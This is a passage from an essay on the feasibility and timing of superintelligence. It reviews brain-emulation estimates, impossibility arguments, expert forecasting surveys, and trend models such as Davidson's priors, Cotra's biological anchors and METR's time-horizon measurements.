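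Nobody knows how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for a model of single molecules. The lowest estimate would require one H100 chip and the highest 10²⁸ of them. An informal poll at a workshop on the subject put the requirement between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, but the attendees were probably more hopeful than most neuroscientists. Carlsmith's own figures are lower because he assumes that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells.

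The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how hard it is to understand a brain well enough to simulate it. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor. They could observe every part of it, but the methods failed to explain how the chip processed information.

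A successful emulation would have human-level intelligence. It could run faster than a brain, and engineers could copy it or experiment with changes to it. But going far beyond human ability would take further discoveries that the roadmap can't list.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Kelly objects that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person can do, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. He expects AI to produce many kinds of mind that are better than ours in some ways and worse in others. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so specialised machines will outperform one that does everything. After two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

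The definition of superintelligence used here doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A judge could check, task by task, whether the machine greatly exceeds the best humans. Chalmers also restates his argument without a general measure of intelligence. If programming ability helps a system create systems that program better, and if it rises together with some kinds of reasoning, both could grow far beyond human level.

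Trade-offs are a stronger objection, but they matter most when resources are fixed. A brain running on 20 watts may have to give up some memory to reason better, whereas a company can build a larger data centre. A general system also doesn't have to outperform a specialised one, because it can use it. A language model, for example, can call a chess program when it needs a good move. Kelly's point still applies to abilities that nobody knows how to build separately or to combine.

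He also says that thinking alone can't cure cancer, because biologists need experiments. That limits how quickly a superintelligence could get results, but it doesn't show that people can't build one.

### Two claims of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof that AI can't reach human level. They consider a machine that learns to behave like a person from examples of situations and human responses. They conclude that this task is intractable, meaning that the computing it needs grows far too fast for any realistic machine.

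The proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses a known hard problem. Given a large set of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, one must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They argue that a machine able to learn human behaviour could also solve this problem. Since no practical machine can solve it, they conclude that no practical machine can learn human behaviour.

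Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the middle of this argument. The machine only needs to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from almost any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, a person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves. A machine could exploit that structure to learn from human behaviour, even if it failed on arbitrary data.

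Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make it intractable to learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Sudoku puzzles of unlimited size are likewise intractable in general, as far as anybody knows, but people solve the ones in newspapers. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy's rebuttal succeeds, though he points out that he hasn't proved the opposite claim either.

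In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a brain or a society. They rely on the idea of an ergodic process, in which what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, so if each starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a few lucky players hold nearly all the money. A typical player, who wins half the rounds, has about 50 cents left.

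The usual mathematical guarantees for machine learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith are right that these guarantees fail when the world keeps changing, but a system may still work without them, and people have no such guarantees either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain copes with new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They accept that the brain is entirely physical, so they agree that a physical system can do this, but they deny that anybody could obtain the model needed to make a computer do the same.

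Landgrebe and Smith's argument works well against copying a brain particle by particle, which would require measuring the state of about 10²⁶ particles. It works less well against machine learning, because engineers don't have to write down a model of the task. AlphaGo Zero, for example, found patterns that nobody could have written out. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on data absent from the training material, so results on new problems can test this view.

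### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that machines will eventually surpass people but that language models are the wrong way to get there. He has argued that mistakes accumulate because these models write one word at a time. If each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course, and an answer of 10,000 words has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

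The calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, but newer models often check their work and go back to correct it. If they catch and fix 99 per cent of their errors, the chance of producing 10,000 words with no remaining errors rises to about 90 per cent. Quantum engineers rely on the same principle when they repair errors faster than new ones appear.

LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through her eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants to build systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people who are born blind reason well, so the comparison doesn't prove that text is insufficient. But if he is right, today's methods may have to change before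 a machine can match people at tasks that depend on a feel for physical objects. His objection affects how, and probably when, people could build a superintelligence more than whether they can.

### Superhuman results in single fields

No human now has a realistic chance against the best chess programs. The people who wrote those programs could not play nearly as well themselves. In chess, at least, human skill was not the upper limit, and people were able to build something that exceeded it.

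Mathematics is a more interesting case because it covers a much wider range of problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Five students got full marks, so the models were excellent but not superhuman.

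Other results were new to everybody. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, from 1969. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős more or less on their own, though he warned that many of the problems on Erdős's list had received little attention. By contrast, in November 2026 an Anthropic model found a new approach to the mathematics behind two encryption standards, a field that specialists had studied closely for years.

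These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, and against the idea that human ability is a general ceiling. They don't show that one system can greatly exceed people at everything. Machine learning extends best where results are easy to check, and proofs and chess games are unusually easy to check. Strong average performance can also hide large gaps in ability. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program much stronger than any human. He used a strategy, found by another program, that exploited a weakness ordinary opponents would not have noticed.

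### The first four questions

| Question | Superintelligence, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does theory permit it? | Probably; no known law or sound proof forbids it, but no theory predicts what a given design could do |
| Is there an existence proof? | Of human-level intelligence, yes, the brain; above that, only in single fields |
| Is there a measurable threshold? | Not an agreed one; many single tasks have one |
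| Does anybody know a route? | Several candidates, but nobody can list the steps that lead past human level |

Researchers may find it hard to agree on a threshold even after they have built very capable machines. Landgrebe and Smith describe problems with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of 138 problems it had examined because a strong model often failed them, 59.4 per cent had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct answers. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test whose solutions models are less likely to have memorised, leading models scored about 23 per cent when it was released in 2025, compared with more than 70 per cent on the older test. By that December OpenAI was reporting 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't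 prove that machines lack an ability.

A test for superintelligence would also have to measure performance that no human can match. That is easy for a chess game or a formal proof. For legal advice or economic policy, the examiners might be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a persuasive but wrong one, and they could wait decades to find out.

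## Superintelligence: dates from expert judgement

Most published dates for superintelligence, or for the AGI that forecasters expect to come first, are people's judgements. Researchers collect these judgements from public statements, questionnaires and forecasting contests, and the dates depend heavily on whom they ask and how.

### Early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. The only one of these forecasts that can still come true is from 1993, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman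 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a much larger collection of 257 predictions made since 1950 in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and the newer predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember it when it passes. They also tested a popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found no sign of it.

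Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' dates could not be told apart from laypeople's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Armstrong and Sotala had used it as if it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, differences appeared. People who worked on AGI, along with futurists, gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and everyone else gave later ones. The clustering at 15 to 25 years did not depend on the misread column.

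As with other technologies, people who expect AI to arrive late or never are less likely to publish a date. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that this moves the median date by less than ten years.

### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey reduces this problem because the people running it choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it widened the sample to six conferences and journals but kept the questions nearly identical.

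One question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same in every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent probability.

| Survey | Responses analysed | Every task | Every occupation |
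|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060, depending on rounding | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. AI Impacts gets these years by fitting a smooth curve through each person's points and averaging the curves, so they are not a typical respondent's answers. For example, if one researcher is certain that AI will reach the goal by 2047 and two others put the chance at 20 per cent, the average is 47 per cent, although two of the three think it unlikely.

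Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for "every task" moved from 45 years ahead to 18. Had the researchers kept to the same date, the gap would have shrunk by eight years instead of 27. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of it may reflect the wider sample, but the questions about single tasks also produced early dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or could write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one.

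The fourth survey appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents had answered it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and that about 10 per cent of recipients replied. Such a low response rate could bias the results even though the sample is large. In 2023 AI Impacts checked for this bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but it could not check whether people who forecast early dates were more likely to respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

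### Every task and every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. In the surveys, it is 56 to 105 years later.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, so few individuals contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should hold similar opinions, and the gap has appeared in all four surveys. The wording must therefore be changing the answers.

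Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether employers would adopt them, so the explanation works only if many people disregarded the instruction. The order of the questions may also matter. In the 2016 survey, people answered the question about all occupations after estimating dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Those jobs may have made them think of hospitals and roads, whereas "every task" brings no particular workplace to mind. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the fourth survey cannot fully explain the gap either.

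The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much smaller for early dates. In 2023 the forecasts reached 10 per cent in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, whereas the 50 per cent dates were 69 years apart. Respondents seem to have had a fairly definite idea of how soon such machines could arrive, but only a very loose idea of how long they might take.

A smaller change in wording also changes the forecast date. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. The second form produces later dates, although someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years.

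Most respondents had probably never worked out a date before the survey, and they based their answers on what the wording suggested. That alone could easily make a single year from such a survey wrong by decades. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same. From 2022 to 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Researchers came to expect AI sooner, though how much sooner depends on the question.

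### From human level to superintelligence

The headline dates are for machines that do human work better and more cheaply than humans. A machine could meet that standard by a small margin, so dating superintelligence requires a further judgement.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which first appeared about a decade earlier, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 on when superintelligence might arrive. They questioned people at two specialist conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most cited authors in AI, and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow was 10 per cent within two years of that point and 75 per cent within thirty.

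Combining the answers gives a rough minimum for the chance of superintelligence by 2070:

0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, or about 38 per cent

The most cited authors were more cautious. Their median answers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that, which together imply roughly a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2080. The combined figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. These authors had even less evidence for the second estimate, because it concerned the behaviour of machines that did not exist.

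### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May of that year. FRI defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

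The panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050. Together these make about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which newspapers could easily misreport as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which happens after 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, give much earlier dates. In July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question had more than 1,700 forecasters. For the weaker version, one system must pass for human in conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of how it interprets pronouns, and learn an old video game. The stronger version adds a longer conversation test, programming problems and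 the assembly of a model car by a robot. The robot task makes this version harder to meet than FRI's definition in one respect. But a system could pass every test and still do legal work worse than most lawyers, so much of the gap between 2032 and 2050 may come from the definitions.

Under a loose definition, some researchers may say the technology already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. For superintelligence, 5.9 per cent said it already existed and 12.7 per cent thought it could take more than 25 years. The results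 show how differently researchers interpret the same definition, though the poll is small and its respondents may not be typical.

### Errors in both directions

FRI can also check some older forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various subjects forecast risks to humanity and some nearer-term events. Four of the AI questions have since resolved. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

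AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. On average, superforecasters had given progress this fast about a 10 per cent chance, and experts about 25 per cent. Superforecasters put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts put it at 8.6 per cent. The typical superforecaster expected the gold in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030, but experimental models reached that standard in July 2025. Specialist knowledge seems to have made the experts' forecasts more accurate, though experts still underestimated the pace of progress.

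The AI Impacts respondents probably made similar mistakes. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal. That looks much too long given the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026. FRI wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

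These errors are in the opposite direction to Simon's and Good's. The newer record is limited evidence, even though the forecasters gave probabilities, because its four errors are not independent. All four tournament questions depended on how fast language models would improve after 2022, and anyone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. The questions also concerned tests with clear scores, which AI companies can work towards directly. In 1957 many people thought a machine that played chess at championship level would have to be generally intelligent, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing else. Forecasters who expect a particular result too late can therefore still overestimate what will follow from it.

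FRI's median of 2050 is 24 years from 2026, and correcting it for past forecasting errors could move it in either direction. Experts in the tournament expected the Olympiad gold to take eight years, and it took three. Shrinking 24 years in the same proportion gives 2035. Simon expected a chess champion in ten years, and it took forty. Stretching 24 years in that proportion gives 2122. The more recent errors deserve more weight because they come from a large group forecasting the kind of system that companies are now building. They are a good reason to expect the next test score sooner than most experts do, but weaker evidence about AGI, which may require abilities that nobody has learned to test.

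Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, forecasting platforms and computing-based models, which they call independent methods, have all moved to earlier dates. The methods use different calculations, but the people behind them read the same news and one another's forecasts, and all of them saw ChatGPT. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods would be.

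### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than people elsewhere. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91 per cent of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff and 5 per cent of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then.

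Staff at AI companies may be better informed, since they see models before the public does. They may also have joined because they already believed that AI would soon be powerful, and many own shares whose value depends on other people believing it. The survey cannot separate these explanations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Academics have their own reasons to be sceptical, because few of them can afford to train the largest models, and rapid success with those models would make other approaches look less important.

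Company heads who forecast AGI within a few years are usually also asking investors for money, as promoters of railways and fusion companies have done. Organisations that warn about AI get more attention when the danger seems close. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. This is hard to achieve, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their own review, which the human authors then checked and revised.

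Forecasts also affect what they predict. An investor who believes in AGI by 2030 may pay for the data centres that bring it closer, while a government that believes the same may order a slowdown. Many forecasters now make their forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress, so if somebody does, no one will be able to tell whether those forecasts were right.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

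On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, an author at the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree mainly about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. He puts Kokotajlo's estimate above 50 per cent and Erdil's at around 20 per cent.

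Erdil's own figure was a little lower. He put the chance of a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research at "maybe" 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, to late 2029. In this scenario, perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months with a roughly fixed supply of computing power. He thinks the evidence is too thin to put a high probability on this, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects that progress will then speed up, probably by a lot, and that weaknesses such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn will disappear fairly quickly.

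Both men have changed their dates considerably. In 2025, Erdil, who then ran a start-up that aimed to automate all work, expected AGI in 2045 or later and found an intelligence explosion implausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. (Patel disclosed at the time that he had invested in the company.) Kokotajlo's team published a scenario in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By January 2026 the team had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In November Kokotajlo returned to 2027. That month his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one outside report on the pace of work at Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Thezvi, a blogger who also takes early dates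 seriously, thought most of the evidence had been available for months.

Forecasters should revise their dates when new evidence arrives. But if a date can move seven years later and then seven years back within about eighteen months, readers shouldn't treat the latest version as much more precise than the earlier ones.

The probabilities are best understood as betting odds. Kokotajlo's team has a detailed model, but such models depend on an assumption about how far the feedback loop would run before it stopped. He and Erdil disagree about that, and each has to judge it for himself. Their figures are not very far apart as odds, since 20 per cent is odds of one to four and 50 per cent is even odds. Evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20 to 50 per cent. Patel says that both men regard the difference as modest and agree that either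 figure is high enough for society to need a plan.

The outcome will be only modest evidence of whose judgement is better. Suppose a listener trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally today, and takes their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 20 and 50 per cent respectively. If there is no explosion by then, the listener should favour Erdil by about 62 to 38, because he gave that result 80 per cent and Kokotajlo gave it 50. If there is one, the listener should favour Kokotajlo by about 71 to 29.

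## Superintelligence: dates from models and trends

Some forecasters calculate a date for advanced AI instead of asking people for one. They start from how long researchers have been trying to build it, the computing power of the brain, AI systems' rising test scores, or a simulation of AI research. Each calculation uses some measured numbers but also needs at least one that forecasters have to guess, because nobody knows how to measure it. That guess usually affects the date more than anything else.

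### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks when someone should expect AGI if they know only that AI research began in 1956, how much effort has gone into it, and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the share of successes. After 64 years without AGI, this gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the chance is 20 per cent.

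The rule is far too optimistic about new projects. Applied in 1956, it gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 50 per cent with a smaller first-year chance, f. This is like imagining one success in 1/f observations. After n real years of failure, there are 1/f + n observations and still only one success, so the chance for the next year is:

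1/(1/f + n)

Davidson's central guess for f is 1/300. By the start of 2026 researchers had failed for 70 years, so the chance for that year was 1/370 and the chance of another failure was 369/370. For the following year, the chance of failure is 370/371, and so on. When the chances for ten years are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 = 0.974

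That leaves about a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026.

Seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the result depends mostly on f, the chance assumed for the first year. If f is 1/100, the ten-year chance is 5.6 per cent, and if f is 1/1,000, it is 0.9 per cent. Davidson chose this range from several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes. He calls his arguments for the range "fairly weak".

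He also tries counting researchers' working years, or increases in computing power, instead of calendar years. Both are growing fast, so the coming years count as more attempts, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 per cent to 8 or 15 per cent. He combines the methods using weights he set by intuition, including 10 per cent on AGI being impossible, and gets 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

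The method excludes, by design, how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low. The formula would give the same answer even if a machine had just come within one task of AGI. It also implies that the typical wait gets longer with each year that passes without AGI, from 299 years in 1956 to 369 years in 2026.

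Davidson's more useful conclusion is that past failure to build AGI doesn't alone justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent. Within his framework, anyone who goes lower must think that people in 1956 should have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### From the brain to a training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the industrial revolution's. Her report on "biological anchors" uses the brain to estimate how much computing developers would need. It assumes that the brain does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. She also had to estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine that runs at this speed.

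One comparison is with a human life. By about the age of 30, a person has lived for a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second her brain has done 10²⁴ operations. Another comparison is with evolution, in case developers have to repeat what evolution did. Cotra estimated that all animals since the first nervous systems had done about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 10¹⁷ times as many.

She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how artificial neural networks learn. Suppose a network does 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ lessons, which are round numbers close to hers. If each lesson takes one second, training requires 10³⁰ operations. If each lesson takes a million seconds, or about twelve days, because it takes that long to see whether an action was right, training requires 10³⁶ operations.

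Cotra estimated how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. In her model, AI arrives when a company can first afford a training run of the required size. Her median date was 2050.

The price of computing and the growth in spending can be measured, although their future values are guesses. The amount of training needed is entirely a guess. If spending has stopped growing, and the price of computing and the amount an algorithm needs each halve every two and a half years (roughly the rates Cotra assumed), a tenfold gain takes about four years. Raising the estimate of the training needed from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations would then delay the forecast date by about 25 years.

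Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with an essay that called forecasts of this kind "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and computers use operations so differently that the number a brain performs is almost no guide to the number an AI would need. He also argued that the requirement depends on what designers know, and that a new idea could reduce it by an unknown factor. Moravec had made a similar brain-based forecast in 1988, predicting human-level AI by 2010. Karnofsky answered that he used Cotra's report mainly to set rough bounds on the date, a more modest use that is easier to defend.

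Events since then support parts of both positions. By 2022, companies had used more than 10²⁴ operations in a single training run, and GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly twenty times that amount. None of these runs produced transformative AI, so matching the brain's lifetime computing was not enough with the methods of the time. But computing and algorithms have advanced faster than forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that a later model by Davidson, which used Cotra's training requirement, originally gave 2040 but gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

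The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasting has a "surprisingly good track record", citing Moravec, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. This is generous, because Moravec's forecast of 2010 was wrong and the other two dates have not arrived. Moravec moved his date to 2040, Kurzweil's is 2029, and Legg gives even odds by 2028.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters can also extend a trend in what AI systems can do. Most tests are unsuitable for this because systems soon get nearly full marks, and the next test uses a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, combined several tests by ranking every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

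METR first times people on tasks that range from one-second steps to projects of many hours, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and software checks whether they succeed. For each system, METR fits a curve:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to finish the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the system succeeds on 75 per cent of four-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 36-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the system itself may finish them in minutes.

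Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A person working full time does about 167 hours in a month. To reach that length from 12 hours, the horizon must double this many times:

log₂(167/12) = 3.8

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over its full series since 2019. Several later estimates were around four months. The 3.8 doublings would therefore take roughly 11 months at the 89-day rate, 15 months at the four-month rate and 25 months at the 196-day rate.

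The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI systems can complete depends on which years and tasks the forecaster uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole history. Using its earlier set of tasks, METR calculated 109 days for the period since 2024. Its new tasks made the trend steeper, although the AI systems had not changed, because they lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

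The starting point is uncertain too. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could be used to find its limit. With a doubling time of four months, reaching a working month would take 20 months from 5 hours, but only 5 months from 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

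METR has since added longer tasks, which allow a rough check on the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new results on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Astra came out seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the forecast for Astra is 40 hours with a four-month doubling time, 63 hours at the fastest rate and 25 at the slowest. The middle forecast was very close to the reported working week, but the comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks again and estimated the human times for the longest ones.

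This result also counts against an earlier prediction of a slowdown, at least so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It argued that they could no longer expand this training so fast once it took a large share of their computing. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, so it may still be right.

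### What the tasks leave out

Critics have attacked both METR's sample of people and its choice of tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small group drawn largely from its own circles. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of the 14 were the kind of security and machine-learning problems that companies deliberately train their models on.

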